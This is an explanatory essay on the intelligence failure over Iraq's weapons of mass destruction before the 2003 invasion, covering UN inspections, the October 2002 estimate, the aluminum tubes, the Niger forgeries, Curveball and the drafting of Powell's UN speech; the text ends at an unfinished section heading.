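# The 2003 Iraq WMD intelligence failure and the credibility of later compliance accusations

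## How Iraq's weapons declarations were checked, 1991 to 2003

In the months before they invaded Iraq in March 2003, the United States and the United Kingdom said publicly that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. These three kinds of weapon are called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The invading forces found no such stocks and no active programs. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

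The American and British charge against Iraq was a compliance accusation, meaning a government's public claim that another state is breaking a disarmament or arms control obligation. It proved to be a false positive, a finding that something forbidden exists when it does not. Before 1991, foreign intelligence agencies had made the opposite error about Iraq, a false negative, by failing to find something forbidden that did exist. Governments have since accused North Korea, Syria, Russia, Iran and China of similar breaches, and each accusation raises the question of how much the mistake of 2003 should count against the accuser. That mistake grew out of rules that required Iraq to prove it no longer had what it once had.

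### The duty to declare

Nobody disputed that Iraq had once possessed these weapons. It used chemical weapons in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and against its own villages. The Arms Control Association's *A Chronology of UN Inspections* gives a death toll of about 5,000 for one attack, on Halabja in March 1988. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991.

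The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms on 3 April 1991 in *Resolution 687*. Iraq had to accept unconditionally the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work. It had fifteen days to give the UN a list of the locations, amounts and types of everything covered. Such a list is an initial declaration, the first full account of weapons, materials or equipment that a state submits under an agreement. The ban on Iraq's exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all of these steps.

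A declaration can describe items wrongly or leave items out. An inspector can discover a wrong description by examining the item. Checking that a declaration is complete is much harder, because an inspector who has counted a hundred declared bombs and found them all in order still doesn't know whether there are undeclared ones.

The Council assigned the checking to two inspectorates, international bodies that can test a state's claims with their own staff and data. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked the nuclear program. Both worked in Iraq until December 1998. By then Iraq had stopped cooperating, and the inspectors withdrew just before three days of American and British air strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council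 Resolution 1441* (2002). A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq kept it out for nearly three years, and UN inspectors did not return until 27 November 2002.

### What outsiders missed and what Iraq hid

Before the Gulf War, foreign intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program. Its extent emerged only after the war, once inspectors could work inside the country. The IAEA (2003) found no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon, but it did find that Iraq had made significant progress before April 1991 in the technologies for producing one.

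Iraq also gave the inspectors their own reasons to distrust it. In June 1991 it blocked them at two sites and removed forbidden equipment. It hid most of its biological weapons program for four years, and converted its main production plant, Al Hakam, to civilian use to disguise its original purpose. According to UNMOVIC's working paper *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of the program by early 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents on a large scale but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, and over the next two years submitted new declarations on its biological, chemical and missile programs.

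After this history, a search that found nothing was weaker evidence that Iraq had complied. An agency that has once overlooked a large program will hesitate to take a lack of evidence as good news, particularly when the state has since been caught lying. US agencies reasoned this way in their 1999 report to Congress, in a passage reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq*. They had no direct evidence that Iraq had restarted its programs after the inspectors left, but they wrote that "given its past behavior, this type of activity must be regarded as likely."

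The reasoning has some merit, since past concealment is a kind of evidence, but analysts can also assume the worst to protect themselves. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general whose November 2003 critique the Carnegie study summarizes, traced Israel's exaggerated estimates of Iraq to 1973, when Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War and a habit of punishing those responsible took hold. Analysts learned that a bleak forecast was safe, because they would be praised if it came true and everyone would be too relieved to complain if it did not.

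### The material balance

The inspectors' main tool for chemical and biological weapons was the material balance, which compares what a state made or imported with what it used, destroyed, lost or still holds. Anything left over is "unaccounted for", meaning that the records don't explain what happened to it. This does not by itself show that it still exists.

*Unravelling the Known Unknowns* (Isenberg and Davis, 2004) reports that Iraq produced over 200,000 chemical munitions and used about half of them against Iran. The clearest example of these large quantities is Iraq's aerial bombs, for which UNMOVIC's working paper and Blix's January 2003 report to the Security Council give figures.

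| Line in the account | Aerial bombs | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Made or bought, 1983–1990 | more than 30,000 | UNMOVIC's total |
| Dropped in the war with Iran | 19,500 | Iraq's declaration |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM supervision | more than 2,000 filled, about 10,000 empty | the inspectors' own count |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | about 2,000 empty | Iraq's statement, not fully verified |
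| Lost in a fire | about 450, filled with mustard agent | Iraq's statement, not fully verified |

The lower four lines add up to roughly 34,000, which is consistent with a total of "more than 30,000" given the rounding. But the figures account for all the bombs only if the second line is right, and that is the only line inspectors could not check by counting. A government that wanted to keep bombs would also be tempted to overstate it, because it would not have to show inspectors in the 1990s any bomb it claimed to have dropped in the 1980s.

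In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found a document in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters that recorded how many bombs the service had used in the Iran-Iraq War, but her Iraqi minders took it from her. Iraq eventually gave it to UNMOVIC. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council that, according to the document, the air force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared 19,500, so about 6,500 bombs were unaccounted for (UNMOVIC's exact figure was 6,526). Blix estimated that they would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, or around 150 kilograms each.

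Strictly speaking, the inspectors had found a disagreement between two Iraqi accounts, as the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, described it. Iraq may have inflated its declaration to cover bombs it was keeping, or the air force paper may have undercounted. Iraq said the paper undercounted because the officer who compiled it in 1995 had left out the bombs stationed at three airbases, whose records were lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing that explanation on 6 March 2003, and asked Iraq for the officer's name and whereabouts. UNMOVIC's paper of that date also described Iraq's inventory of chemical and biological bombs as "presumably eliminated", which got far less attention than the 6,500 missing bombs. UNMOVIC was more worried about Iraq's ability to build new ones.

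How much a gap mattered also depended on what was missing. Iraqi quality-control records found by UNSCOM showed that nerve agent in rocket warheads degraded within months. Mustard agent lasts much longer, and UNMOVIC found that it was still highly pure in artillery shells more than twelve years old. The roughly 550 mustard shells that Iraq could not account for were therefore more serious than their number suggests.

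### Why the gaps would not close

Discrepancies in Iraq's weapons declarations were hard to resolve because Iraq had destroyed many of the records along with the weapons.

Iraqi officials later admitted that they had kept some weapons for about two months after Resolution 687. By their account, Hussein Kamal ordered the destruction of the remaining bombs, warheads, bulk agents and missiles in early July 1991. Iraq destroyed them that summer without telling the inspectors. It said that it wanted to be rid of items that would complicate and prolong its dealings with UNSCOM, but the secret destruction complicated and prolonged them further. Iraq's other reasons for leaving doubt about its weapons emerged only after the war. Because the resolution required supervised destruction, Iraq broke its obligations by destroying the weapons in secret, and inspectors had to work out from the craters what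 had been destroyed.

The reconstruction went badly for the R-400, a bomb designed for release at low altitude. Iraq declared 1,200 of them in 1992 and raised the total to 1,550 after it admitted the biological program in 1995. It said it had burned and blown up some in 1991 and melted down the surplus, but the only document it offered as evidence of the melting did not mention R-400s. An Iraqi general said the inventory listing each bomb's serial number and filling was gone. UNSCOM could not account for at least 300 to 350 of the bombs.

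In 1997, UNSCOM inspectors dug at the Al Azzizziyah firing range and identified three intact bombs and fragments of about twenty more, then stopped for fear of unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed the digging in February 2003, and by 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. This was real cooperation, but UNMOVIC judged that it was unlikely to resolve the questions about Iraq's biological bombs. Their base plates looked the same as those of the chemical version, and possibly the same as those of the conventional bomb Iraq had copied, so counting base plates could not show how many biological bombs there were. Even a perfect count would have had to be compared with a production total that nobody trusted. Iraq's account also contained at least one error. A photograph showed biological R-400 bombs in October 1991 at an airbase where Iraq said there had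 never been any.

Iraq's claims about liquid agents were harder to check. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in the summer of 1991. Blix told the Security Council that there was little evidence for the amount produced and no convincing evidence that it had been destroyed. If the anthrax had been poured away twelve years earlier, it is hard to see what could have proved it other than records that Iraq said it no longer had.

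Far fewer questions remained about Iraq's nuclear program. By December 1998 the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues, although according to the Carnegie study the agency could not verify Iraq's claims to have destroyed some equipment.

### Resolution 1441 and the 12,000 pages

On 8 November 2002, under heavy American pressure, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, the text of which appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The Council found Iraq already in "material breach", a violation that goes to the heart of an obligation, and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Inspectors gained the right to go anywhere immediately and interview anyone in private. Iraq had thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programs.

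Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate fully would constitute a further material breach, to be reported to the Council for assessment. The "and" left room for argument over whether a false or incomplete declaration was enough on its own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion written for the Vice President's counsel, concluded that it was.

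Council members also disagreed about what a breach would permit. France welcomed the removal of any automatic use of force. China and Russia held that only UNMOVIC and the IAEA could report violations. The American representative said that nothing in the text prevented a state from acting to defend itself or to enforce UN resolutions.

Under this arrangement, if Iraq had no weapons and declared none, every government already convinced that it had some would consider the declaration false, and therefore a new breach.

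Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December 2002. Blix found useful new material on missiles and biotechnology for the period since 1998. Most of the rest reprinted earlier documents and resolved none of the open questions. In his first public reaction, Blix said the declaration offered "relatively little" evidence on the weapons programs, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said that assessing it would take further work, including on the ground. The United States and Britain went further in a later draft resolution, which CBS News published. It called for the Council to note that the declaration contained false statements and omissions.

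In a 1999 document, Iraq acknowledged importing about 650 kilograms of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. It resubmitted the document in December 2002 without the table showing the import, and with the pages renumbered. Blix thought the removal looked deliberate, and said that this much medium could have produced about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq's foreign minister replied that Iraq had declared all its imports, but Blix said this assertion was not evidence.

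### What Blix would not presume

By late January 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Iraq had opened every site, all but one of them promptly. It cooperated less on substance. All eleven people the inspectors asked to interview in Baghdad refused to speak without an Iraqi official present. The inspectors also found a few empty chemical rocket warheads. Blix said that these might be leftovers, as Iraq claimed, or might be part of a larger hidden stock.

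Iraqi officials argued that they should be presumed innocent. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, would presume neither innocence nor guilt. On 14 February 2003, he told the Security Council that 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. "One must not jump to the ..." he said, but he added that the possibility could not be excluded.

That accurately described what a material balance can establish, but it was of little use to a government that wanted an answer. The Carnegie study found that all estimates of Iraq's chemical and biological stocks started from what UNSCOM could not account for in 1998. These included the American National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002. An NIE is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question, with dissents recorded. In this one, the agencies had already taken the step Blix warned against and judged that Iraq had the weapons.

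The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, as Blix recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003). The war began the next day, less than two weeks after UNMOVIC had listed Iraq's explanation about the three airbases as still under review.

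## The evidence behind the US claims, and how it failed

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war with Iraq, several members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the US intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written an NIE on that subject alone. An NIE normally takes months, but they finished this one in about three weeks. They completed it on 1 October, ten days before Congress voted to authorize the use of force.

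*The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on the failure, records analysts' complaints about how quickly the estimate was produced. An Energy Department analyst said the scientific debate that normally takes four to six months did not happen. A State Department analyst who disagreed with a judgment about Iraqi drones blamed the speed of the process for his not joining the Air Force's dissent. Even so, most of the analysts said more time would not have changed their main conclusions. They had assembled much of the text from papers they had already written. The committee agreed that the deadline caused none of the fundamental errors.

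### The October 2002 estimate

US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They believed it had resumed making mustard and nerve agents, and that most parts of its biological program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Most agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. In July 2003 the White House released excerpts from the classified National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), including confidence levels for some of the judgments and dissents from three agencies. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* sets these excerpts beside the version published before the war.

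| Judgment | Stated confidence | Dissent in the key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | None |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The Energy Department agreed that it was, but not that the aluminum tubes were part of it |
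| Iraq is developing drones, probably to deliver biological agents | Not given | Air Force intelligence thought they were mainly for reconnaissance |
| Saddam Hussein might share such weapons with al-Qaeda if desperate | Low | None |

The agencies also had high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs", though they conceded that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. As in their 1999 report to Congress, they relied on Iraq's past concealment in place of the evidence they lacked.

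On 4 October the CIA director published an unclassified paper with almost the same key judgments as the classified text. The paper dropped "We assess that" from the sentence on chemical production, which now began "Baghdad has begun". It also attributed the disagreement over the aluminum tubes to some "specialists", when whole agencies had dissented. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted forty qualifications in the declassified excerpts that officials usually left out in public. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that even the classified text should have put "we assess" before its flat statement that Baghdad had biological weapons.

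The fullest account of the evidence behind these judgments is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed to explain the failure. The commission criticized analysts for turning their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons into a presumption, and then demanding evidence that it did not. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself.

### Aluminum tubes

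In early 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes from Hong Kong, The New York Times reported in 2004. The tubes were 81 millimetres in diameter and made of 7075-T6, an extremely hard alloy. After one shipment was seized on its way to Iraq, the agencies obtained samples and began to argue about what the tubes were for.

The CIA thought the aluminum tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a rotor, a very fast-turning tube that has to be strong and precisely made. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) argued that the tubes' alloy, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what a conventional weapon would need. The CIA became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called the tubes'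 use as rocket casings "highly unlikely".

The Energy Department, which holds most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were probably rocket casings. Iraq had an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, copied from the Italian Medusa. In 1996 it had declared to the IAEA that the rocket used 7075-T6 aluminum. The new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in that rocket, including wall thickness.

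The Army center had rejected the rocket explanation partly because it thought the tubes' walls were too thick. Its two main rocket analysts later said that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. They could easily have found similar rockets, too, because the commission found that Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used the same alloy in theirs. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa. The agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

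The evidence was more evenly balanced on whether the tubes would have made good rotors, and some of it supported the CIA. Iraq had earlier experimented with thick-walled aluminum rotors, the only designs it had built without extensive foreign help. In a contractor's first test, a tube spun successfully at 60,000 revolutions a minute. Further tests in January 2003 initially seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA blamed the test equipment, and the contractor issued a correction that the Energy Department did not accept.

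All the agencies, including the Energy Department, agreed that Iraq could use the tubes to enrich uranium, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tested them for the CIA, found that they would do it badly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German engineers before the Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough material for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many. The quantity is easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets, which an army uses up. In its dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau cited the quantity, the way Iraq tested the tubes, and how little Iraq did to keep the purchases secret.

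Much of the dispute therefore concerned what Iraq wanted the tubes for rather than what they could do. CIA briefers told policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' purpose but agreed that centrifuge use was possible. Many CIA and DIA analysts considered that agreement enough to treat the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program.

The National Intelligence Estimate presented a price of up to $17.50 per aluminum tube as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. Those tolerances did look excessive for a rocket, but they were looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had required. The department also noted that inexperienced engineers often set needlessly strict limits when they copy a foreign design.

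Analysts at the Army center called Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets "a poorly disguised cover story". *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, says that in December 2002 CIA analysts faulted Iraq's 12,000-page declaration for failing to acknowledge or explain the tubes. Analysts thus treated both Iraq's explanation and its failure to mention the tubes as deception.

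Doubts about the tubes were public well before the invasion. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), a Washington research group, wrote that officials spoke in early September 2002 as if nobody disagreed with them about the tubes, and had to admit the disagreement after the institute revealed it. The Washington Post (2003) reported in January that there was "significant disagreement within the intelligence services". In March, IAEA head ElBaradei, whose inspectors had been able to investigate inside Iraq, reported no evidence that Iraq was buying the tubes for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

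### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. One of them gave the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement, dated July 2000, to sell 500 tons. The story seemed plausible because earlier reporting had mentioned a planned visit to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican.

Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract and would have known of one. But he also described meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He had let the subject drop because of UN sanctions. Wilson's trip gave reason to doubt that Niger had sold Iraq any uranium,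 and some reason to think Iraq might have wanted it.

The agencies wrote in the NIE that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium. They said they could not confirm any delivery, and left the subject out of the key judgments. A CIA nuclear analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he wished they had qualified the word "vigorously" as well. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims that Iraq sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but its opinion appeared in an annex on page 84. The document was 93 pages long, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that obtained a heavily censored copy.

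Iraq's motive for buying African uranium was also open to question, because it already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at its Tuwaitha nuclear site, which the IAEA inspected every year. The CIA made this point in an October 2002 message, reproduced in the Senate committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and called the Africa story "overblown". Iraq might still have wanted uranium that inspectors did not know about, and the Energy Department thought that any secret attempt to buy some would be a significant sign of a weapons program.

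On 9 October 2002, days after the agencies finished the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed sale. The State Department passed them to parts of the CIA, which neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters, because the documents had already gone to the State Department through embassy channels. That month the department's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. CIA analysts did not obtain copies until several months later.

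In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, asked what evidence there was of an Iraqi nuclear program apart from the tubes. The CIA's weapons analysts replied with a paper that cited Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium and did not mention the doubts about the documents. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The CIA had reviewed the speech but still had not checked the documents.

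The United States then gave copies to the IAEA, which immediately identified them as forgeries. *Case Study* lists faulty letterheads and stamps, forged signatures, misspelled words and wrong titles for officials. One document relied on an out-of-date law. Another described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which anyone with a calendar could have seen was a Friday.

When the CIA finally examined the documents from Rome, it agreed with the IAEA that they were forged. It withdrew the three original reports in early April 2003, after the invasion, and concluded that the foreign service had based them on the forged documents. The documents therefore could not have confirmed the reports.

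### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The NIE's most detailed claim was that Iraq could make biological weapons in laboratories on trucks and rail cars, which it could move to avoid inspectors. Nearly all the information came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball".

Curveball was an asylum seeker questioned by Germany's BND, which the commission did not name. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told the Germans. He said that Iraq had several mobile production units, one of them working since 1997, and that he had witnessed an accident at one that killed twelve people in 1998. His account helped turn an earlier judgment that Iraq could have biological weapons into the NIE's statement that it did.

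The Germans refused to let American intelligence officers question Curveball. They said he would not speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he did not speak English. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA did meet him, to see whether he showed signs of exposure to biological agents or vaccination against them. The evaluation was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a bad hangover.

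The DIA branch that distributed the reports did not try to check who the source was or whether he could have known what he claimed. Its officials called themselves a conduit and said the analysts who read the reports were responsible for judging them. The analysts could check whether the machinery would work, whether the story was consistent and whether the buildings existed, but they could not tell from a report whether the man had done the job he described.

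Warnings accumulated nonetheless:

- In early 2001 the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him.
- That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of his supposed production site showed a wall across the route that the trucks would have taken. American analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
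- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of his account.
- In about September 2002 the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans asked one of their representatives for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked publicly.

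The last of these conversations led to a meeting at the CIA on 19 December. An officer from that division argued that the agency should not rely on Curveball, because nobody had properly vetted him and his reporting had become less helpful once he had the German equivalent of a green card. A biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The officer said the support showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, not that anyone was making biological weapons there. The officer's argument was stronger, because an engineer who had worked in Iraq could describe real buildings and plausible equipment and still lie about what was in the buildings.

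The assistant who called the meeting deferred to the analyst, who knew the case best, and wrote a summary for the CIA's deputy director that emphasized the detail of the reporting and played down the division's doubts. The next day the Germans again refused access to Curveball but agreed that the United States could use his information publicly if it protected the source. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany reported that the German service had been unable to verify what he said, and urged "the most serious consideration" before using it. The division chief says he also warned the CIA's director and deputy director personally, but both men deny it. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the claim at the UN on 5 February.

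The NIE cited Curveball and three other sources for its claim about mobile laboratories. Each of the three had supplied a single report. One, also an asylum seeker, took back his claims in October 2003. A second came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report or attached the warning to it. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it ended up in the NIE. Without these two sources, the only support besides Curveball's reporting was the third source's report.

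The NIE also called Curveball "credible". The agencies apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a member of Congress would naturally have taken this to mean he was a trustworthy witness.

American investigators who went to Iraq after the invasion learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. Travel records later confirmed that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed fatal accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, but he could not explain the wall. It withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, publicly admitted he had made the story up.

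### The chemical stockpile

In early 2002 the agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agent. By October they had raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tonnes, "much of it added in the last year", although they wrote in the same sentence that they had little specific information about the stockpile.

Nobody had seen or measured these stocks. The lower figure of 100 tonnes came from a 1999 estimate based on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on how much agent Iraq could make from ingredients that were unaccounted for. For the upper figure, analysts considered the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War and how much agent its remaining weapons could deliver. The range was therefore an estimate of how much agent Iraq could have had, but the word "probably" in front of it made it look like an estimate of Iraq's actual stocks.

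The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons depended mainly on satellite images. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Some were Samarra tanker trucks, a distinctive type that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War. The analysts concluded that the trucks were moving chemical weapons at about eleven sites. They inferred from the number of trips that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces, and therefore that it must have made more within the past year.

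Each step depended on the one before, so the uncertainty should have grown with each step. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that the trucks carry chemical weapons. If they do, he is 80 percent sure that the army has received them, and if that is also true, he is 80 percent sure that Iraq has restarted production. He should then be only about 51 percent sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The agencies stated flatly that production had restarted. The commission noted that the trucks could also have been there to supply water or put out fires, in which case the first step was wrong and the later steps had no support.

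The increase in truck traffic may not have been real either. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice more trucks. If a tanker is at a depot one day in three, three satellite pictures a month will show it about once and nine will show it about three times, even though the tanker comes no more often.

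Satellites had not regularly photographed the Al Musayyib Barracks, a site important to the argument, before March 2002. Analysts therefore lacked the baseline of older pictures that they had for sites with long, regular coverage. Some analysts did not know that coverage had increased. The commission concluded that the apparent rise in activity "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra pictures.

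Informants added little. The agencies considered none of their reports of large-scale production highly reliable, and only six moderately reliable. One informant, a defector who had worked as a chemist, made a claim about nerve agent and also said that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts rejected the combined weapon as absurd but still used his claim about nerve agent. Another informant reported a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans contain ricin, a different poison, so analysts assumed that the factory could make both. In each case, analysts corrected or discarded the obvious mistakes and kept the rest, which made the informants look more reliable than they were.

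The DIA had been more cautious weeks before the NIE. In a September 2002 paper quoted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, it said it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons. In November, after the NIE, the agencies acknowledged that they had not identified Iraq's key production plants and had almost no information on the size, composition or location of its stockpile. Yet in January 2003 they repeated the estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes.

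### Which evidence was independent

The four claims were not all independent. Some of the agencies' confidence in one came from another, so a mistake in one could lead to a mistake in the other. A CIA analyst told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence", meaning that the reports of mobile biological laboratories had made colleagues surer about the chemical weapons. Curveball had therefore strengthened the case for a chemical stockpile without saying anything about one. Together, the claims had looked stronger than any one of them because they concerned different weapons and seemed to come from different sources.

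The near-agreement on Iraq's nuclear program was also weaker than it looked, because the agencies doubted important parts of each other's evidence. The CIA believed in the program mainly because of the tubes, which the Energy Department thought were for rockets. The department believed in it partly because of the reports about African uranium, which the other agencies gave little weight. One of the department's analysts later conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program, though he said nobody had pressured it.

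The number of agencies behind a claim was no better a guide to its strength than the number of sources. At the meeting to settle the text of the NIE, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite images both sided with the CIA on the tubes. Neither specialized in rockets or centrifuges, so their support increased the majority but was little evidence about the tubes. The president's daily intelligence briefing created a similar impression over time, because a series of its short articles on one subject could look like growing confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

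Some evidence was independent, such as the dimensions of the Nasser 81, the satellite pictures of the wall and the IAEA's examination of the Niger documents. All of it counted against the American claims. Analysts could explain much of it away because they expected Iraq to deceive them. That expectation had a sound historical basis, but it affected how they read the evidence for all four claims, so if they were wrong about Iraq's behavior, they could make the same error in each.

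The agencies judged Iraq's missiles more accurately where they had better evidence. They correctly said that Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly beyond the UN's 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq had already tested one version past that distance. They also said that Iraq was hiding up to a few dozen older Scud-type missiles, but they had inferred this largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts, and Iraq had none.

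## The presentation to the Security Council, 5 February 2003

By mid-January 2003 President Bush had decided on military action against Iraq, according to his secretary of state, Colin Powell. Powell had urged him the previous August to take the dispute to the UN and try to avoid a war. Now Bush asked him to present the American case to the Security Council.

In *Colin Powell* (Breslow, 2016), an interview for the American television series Frontline, Powell said he thought Bush had chosen him because people would believe him. Bush gave much the same reason in his memoirs, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. He wrote that Powell had "credibility as a highly respected diplomat" and that everyone knew Powell was reluctant to go to war. In 2002 some 88 percent of Americans had a favorable view of Powell, according to WNYC's *The Good Soldier*. Bush had also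 agreed to seek a second UN resolution if Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wanted one, and he thought laying out the evidence was the best way to get it.

### Drafting at the CIA

The speech began as an answer to Iraq's 12,000-page declaration. In December 2002 the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, asked the CIA to prepare a response. The staff found the first draft less detailed than the October NIE and asked for more detail. On 24 January they asked for more material because they thought the nuclear case was weak. The CIA official in charge of the draft learned only on 28 January that Powell would deliver it.

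Powell's staff also received a text of more than 40 pages from Vice President Cheney's office. Vanity Fair reported that a team led by Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, had put it together. Powell called it "totally inadequate" because his staff could not trace its claims to their sources. He asked for more time, but Bush had already announced the date, which left Powell about four days. He sent his chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, to CIA headquarters to start again from the NIE, and soon joined him there.

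Powell relied on the NIE, which at least had sources behind it, and so inherited its errors. He tried to exclude weak evidence by demanding corroboration. A State Department official recalled that "single source information did not go in the speech", but a CIA analyst and another official said they knew of no such rule, and at least one claim in the final text came from a single report.

The meetings to prepare the speech did remove some unsound claims. In one draft, Powell was to say that an Iraqi aluminum tube was so precisely round that rolling it under his hand would deform it. Energy Department engineers later said this was wrong. He also left out the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, which Bush had made to Congress eight days before.

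### What the State Department's analysts flagged

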